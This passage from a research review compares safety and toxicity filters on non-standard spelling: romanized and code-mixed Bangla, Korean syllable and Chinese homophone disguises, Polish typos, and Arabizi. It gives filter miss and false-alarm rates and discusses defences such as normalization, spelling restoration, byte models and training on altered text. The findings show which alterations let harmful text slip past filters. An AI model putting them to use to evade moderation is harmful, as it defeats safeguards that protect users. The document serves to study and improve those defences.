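Such figures reflect many causes. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the written form by testing filters on the same 2,049 Bangla prompts in three versions: one in Bangla script, one in Latin letters, which many Bangla speakers use online, and one with about 40% of its words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu. Six general language models, asked to classify the prompts, let through an average of 47.0% of the harmful ones in Bangla script, 49.1% in the mixed version and 63.4% in Latin letters. The table shows three of these models, followed by three guard models.

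| Filter | Missed harm, Bangla script | Missed harm, Latin letters | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

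Llama Guard 3 seems to do better with Latin letters, but it flagged more harmless text as well as more harmful text. IndicGuard's results show that a test can leave out a lot. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that, on the developers' own test, the filter had an average F1 of 0.88 on prompts in ten Indic languages, almost the same as in English (0.89).

The reported rates of missed harm in Bangla script may be too high, because Kabir and colleagues labelled prompts by their category in earlier datasets, not one by one. Even a mild question from a category such as "mental health" counts as harmful. The difference in rates between scripts is more reliable, because the prompts and labels stay the same. But a program produced the romanized versions and nobody checked them, so they may differ from what people type.

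PolyGuard-Qwen misses almost twice as much harm in romanized Bangla as in Bangla script, but fine splitting can't be the main reason, because romanization makes tokens longer. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bangla dialects, reports that Qwen3's tokenizer uses 1.07 tokens per character for Bangla script and 0.40 for Latin letters. PolyGuard-Qwen comes from the same family of models and presumably gets similar counts. Unfamiliar text is a likelier reason, since romanized Bangla has no standard spelling and drops distinctions that the Bangla script makes, such as vowel length.

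Kabir and colleagues also trained their own filter from MuRIL, a model with 237 million parameters that Google pretrained on Indian languages, including transliterated text. They varied only the written form of the training prompts. The table gives F1 scores for sorting prompts into four levels of severity.

| Training prompts | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
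| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The tokenizer is the same in every row, so the recovery from 39.4 to 84.4 comes from training. The version trained on all three forms missed at most 1% of harmful prompts in any form. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts are customer complaints built from templates. The training set contains many more like them, so a model can learn to recognize such complaints without learning what harmless Bangla conversation looks like.

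### Disguised words in Korean and Chinese

Korean writers can disguise a word by changing its syllable blocks while keeping its sound. For example, 여러분 (*yeoreobun*, "everyone") sounds the same as 열어분, in which the consonant ㄹ moves from the second block to the first. Two of the three code points change, so a token for the whole word no longer matches it.

In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected such patterns from online reviews and turned them into rules. They applied the rules to 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, making three altered versions of each pair. The table shows F1 scores for XLM-R, a multilingual toxicity classifier.

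| Further training | Clean Korean | Altered Korean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Clean sentences | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Altered sentences | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on clean Korean raised the classifier's score on clean text by 16 points but lowered its score on altered text by 3. Training on altered sentences recovered most of the loss without lowering the score on clean text. However, the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the classifier may have learned those rules rather than a general ability to read disguised Korean.

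Lee and colleagues link the errors of another classifier, trained on the altered sentences, to disrupted token boundaries. The classifier made mistakes on 35% of sentences with changed spacing or syllable order and on 27% of those with sound-based changes. But it also made mistakes on 36% of sentences with added symbols and emojis, which can leave the words intact.

In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) altered about 28% of the characters in toxic Chinese comments in eight ways and asked nine language models to classify the altered comments. They discarded altered sentences that native speakers rated as hard to read. The table shows the share of toxic comments that four of the models detected.

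| Model | Unaltered | Average of eight changes | Traditional characters | Same-sounding characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 72.6% | 93.7% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1% | 59.5% | 82.4% | 39.0% |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% | 68.1% |

Replacing a simplified character with its traditional form usually changes the code point and the token, just as substituting a same-sounding character does. Yet detection hardly fell with traditional characters, and for GPT-4o it rose. The models have evidently learned from ordinary text that the two forms mean the same thing, so changing a token does little harm when the model has learned what the new one means.

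The language of the instructions also affected the results. These figures come from instructions in Chinese. With English instructions, GPT-4o's average on the altered comments fell to 44.3%, although the comments and their tokens were the same. For Arabic, *What Majority Labels Hide* reports the reverse, with English instructions giving a higher F1 score in 34 of 40 comparisons.

### Typos and missing accents in Polish

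Some misspellings are accidental rather than attempts to evade a filter. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested filters on 900 Polish texts, then made between one and 20 random changes to each, including missing accents, keyboard slips and scanning errors. The results are F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe text.

| Filter | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on their Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
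| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

A filter can resist typos while still reading ordinary tokens, as the small Polish model HerBERT does. Adding over 140,000 training examples, mostly machine-translated, raised HerBERT's score on clean text to 0.935 but lowered its score on altered text to 0.879. The cleaner, more uniform training text may have made the model less tolerant of errors, though the study does not test this.

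F1 alone doesn't show whether GPT-4.1's score dropped because the model flagged safe texts that looked odd or because it missed harmful ones. Either is possible, since a filter that calls every text unsafe would score 0.44 on this test.

### False alarms on ordinary writing

There is much less evidence about harmless text in non-standard spelling, partly because test sets contain so little of it. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a shortage of good multilingual moderation benchmarks, so its developers machine-translated English ones. Machine translation tends to produce standard spelling, so these tests probably contain few words that are missing accents, spelled in dialect or romanized.

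*Sexism detection* (2021), a paper on Algerian Arabic, explains that many people write online in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. In "Rani fer7ana" ("I am happy"), the 7 stands for the Arabic letter ح. In Polish or English, a digit inside a word is often a typo or an attempt to disguise the word, so a filter trained to flag such words could also flag ordinary Arabizi.

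Training a model on a dialect may not be enough to prevent errors. *What Majority Labels Hide* compares two related Arabic models, one of them already adapted to Moroccan Arabic. The adapted model did better on all three test sets, but its lead was largest on Moroccan text in only two of four comparisons. The study recommends separate scores for each dialect because a pooled score can hide large differences between them.

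*Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites research in which classifiers flagged neutral statements because they mentioned a group, such as women, that often appears in abusive training examples. A study of accents or dialect has to separate this effect from the effect of spelling. None of these evaluations reports how often missing accents alone cause false alarms.

### The Perspective API's byte model

*Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) mentions earlier classifiers that worked on characters because Arabic tweets contain so many creative spellings. The best-known later character-based filter is the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity.

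*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads UTF-8 bytes. Around each position, the model scores blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and averages their vectors, weighted by score. It then halves the length of the sequence and passes it to an ordinary network.

They trained it on 38 million labelled comments, mostly English, and compared it with two models that use tokens. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

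| Test language | Custom mBERT (tokens) | mT5 base (tokens) | Perspective's model (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Average of 12 languages | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.919 |

The byte model had the highest average, 0.013 above the better token model, which was 0.066 above the other token model. Reading bytes was therefore not the main source of the differences. The comparison with mT5 is also uneven, because the byte model was pretrained partly on billions of online comments and mT5 was not.

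Lees and colleagues tested altered spelling only in English, replacing up to half the letters with similar-looking symbols. A smaller version of the byte model did best at every level of alteration. After training on comments with 30% of letters altered, it reached an AUC of 0.860 and a small mT5 reached 0.845, so training removed most of the disadvantage of using tokens on this test.

The byte model still raised false alarms about sentences that mentioned certain groups. For some terms, including Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", it ranked harmless sentences containing the term as more toxic than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

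Jigsaw put the larger byte model into service for ten languages in December 2021, with a median response time of about 0.2 seconds. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and the company will not help users move to a replacement.

### What the defences repair and what they lose

#### Normalization

Cleaning the text before tokenization needs no retraining. *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, undoes look-alike letter substitutions, spacing within words, repeated letters, and digits used as letters. Without this step, six kinds of alteration lowered its average score from 0.496 to 0.405 and changed 8.7% of its verdicts. The clean-up recovered 0.069 of the 0.091 lost and cut changed verdicts to 3.0%. It completely removed the damage from look-alike letters. The developers acknowledge that they tested it only on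 alterations they could generate themselves.

The same operations can damage ordinary text in another language or script:

| Operation | What it is meant to repair | Harmless writing it would damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters | foreign letters in Latin text | Russian кот ("cat") gets a Latin o and may lose its token |
| Remove combining marks | added accents | Polish *sąd* ("court") becomes *sad* ("orchard"), and Hindi नमस्ते becomes नमसत |
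| Remove invisible characters | characters hidden inside words | Persian می‌خواهم ("I want") loses the mark that keeps its two parts from joining |
| Turn digits into letters | digits used as letters | Arabizi "fer7ana" becomes "fertana" |

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested normalization on detectors of AI-written text, which face the same look-alike letters. Unicode's full list of confusable characters undid 98.0% of the substitutions, while a hand-picked list of 47 pairs undid 61.8%. But the full list made four of nine detectors flag more human writing as AI-written, and the short list caused no such increase. TokSuite showed that the common NFKC form of normalization also misses some substitutions, such as Arabic letters typed in Farsi words.

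*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, worked better when its developers normalized only the text it had to classify. Normalizing the training text too removed the altered examples the model could have learned from.

#### Restoring the spelling

A second approach is to guess the original word. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searched for Chinese character sequences that sound like words on a list of abusive terms, ignoring tones and common regional differences in pronunciation. Matching by sound alone is very unreliable because it also pairs unrelated words, such as 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") and 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, "troll"). On one dataset, only 9.7% of the character replacements were correct.

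Ma and colleagues then added a language model that compares how likely the whole sentence is before and after each replacement. This raised the share of correct replacements to 90.4%, but the share of disguised characters restored fell from 77.8% to 64.1%. The method can only restore words on its list, and they did not measure how much it helps a toxicity filter.

Korean is harder for current tools. Lee and colleagues asked models to restore neutral sentences that had been altered, and scored the results out of 100 by how much their letter sequences overlapped with the originals. Qwen 2.5 scored 36.3 after training on the task and GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 when given five examples, while native speakers averaged 82.1. On 144 reviews from real websites, the trained Qwen model scored 22.0.

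Converting romanized text to its native script also has limits. *5-Dialects-BN* reports that a fixed set of conversion rules recovered almost none of the loss in Bangla, and concludes that romanization destroys information. But the rules got 14% to 21% of characters wrong, so these errors may have caused part of the remaining loss. A trained converter does better, but *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) reports slightly more errors for Bengali than for Hindi because romanized Bengali spelling varies more.

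#### Training on altered text

Training on altered text is the best-supported defence, given the recoveries in Bangla and Korean, but its results depend heavily on how the examples are chosen. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on ten Chinese examples. On the three kinds of alteration they tested, detection rose from between 51% and 73% to at least 95%, but false alarms on harmless comments rose from 2.7% to 30.6%. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead raised detection to between 87% and 92% and false alarms to 4.0%.

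The Korean training set pairs every altered toxic sentence with an altered neutral one, so the classifier cannot use odd spelling alone to tell them apart. This may explain why its score on clean text did not drop. For Chinese, even the original false-alarm rate of 2.7% needs checking, because GPT-4o mini's reported F1 score of 0.60 is too low to be consistent with it if both come from the same test.

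#### Bytes and reasoning

Reading bytes protects a filter from broken tokens, but not from every kind of change. A Cyrillic "a" has different bytes from a Latin one, and Chinese characters with the same sound usually have unrelated bytes. Korean bytes reflect a syllable's first consonant, but the test of Perspective's model was in English, so it doesn't measure how much this helps.

Reasoning could help a model work out what an altered spelling stands for, but the evidence so far is weak. The reasoning model o3-mini lost 21.7 points on altered Chinese, more than GPT-4o did. Yang and colleagues gave models extra examples and had native speakers check the models' explanations. Many explanations showed that the model had not understood the disguised word, even though its verdict was right. Newer reasoning models may do better, but none of these studies compares the same model with and without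 reasoning on altered spelling.

A related idea is to ask a chat model to check a prompt before answering it. Kabir and colleagues calculated that, for the six models tested in Bangla script, such a check would lower the share of harmful requests the models complied with only from 35.8% to 30.2%. A model that fails to recognize a harmful request when answering it often also fails when classifying it.

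### Tokenizer or safety training

Researchers have shown that some filters depend on segmentation, so tokenization must contribute to their errors, but how much it contributes to the gap between languages is unclear. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes that a model applies its safety training less reliably when the tokenizer splits a language's words into many fragments. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also describes fragmentation as a likely factor, but it reports failures in which the model clearly understood a harmful request and still did not refuse, which point to missing safety training.

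*IndicSafe* (2026) argues that script coverage does not explain why safety is uneven across 12 South Asian languages, because two tokenizers produced no unknown tokens in any of them. This is weak evidence about segmentation, since a tokenizer can avoid unknown tokens and still split every letter into bytes. The two tokenizers also belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chat models whose safety the study measured.

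Token counts alone can't answer the question either. *The Token Tax* (2025), which tests general knowledge rather than safety, found lower accuracy in languages with more tokens per word in all 50 comparisons, although only 12 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It notes that these languages also have less training data, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

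None of these studies trains the same filter on the same safety examples with different tokenizers. TokSuite's 14 models, which differ mainly in their tokenizers, would be a good starting point. Fine-tuning each on identical safety data, then varying the amount of that data, would show how much of a language's missed harm and false alarms comes from the tokenizer and how much from the amount of safety data.
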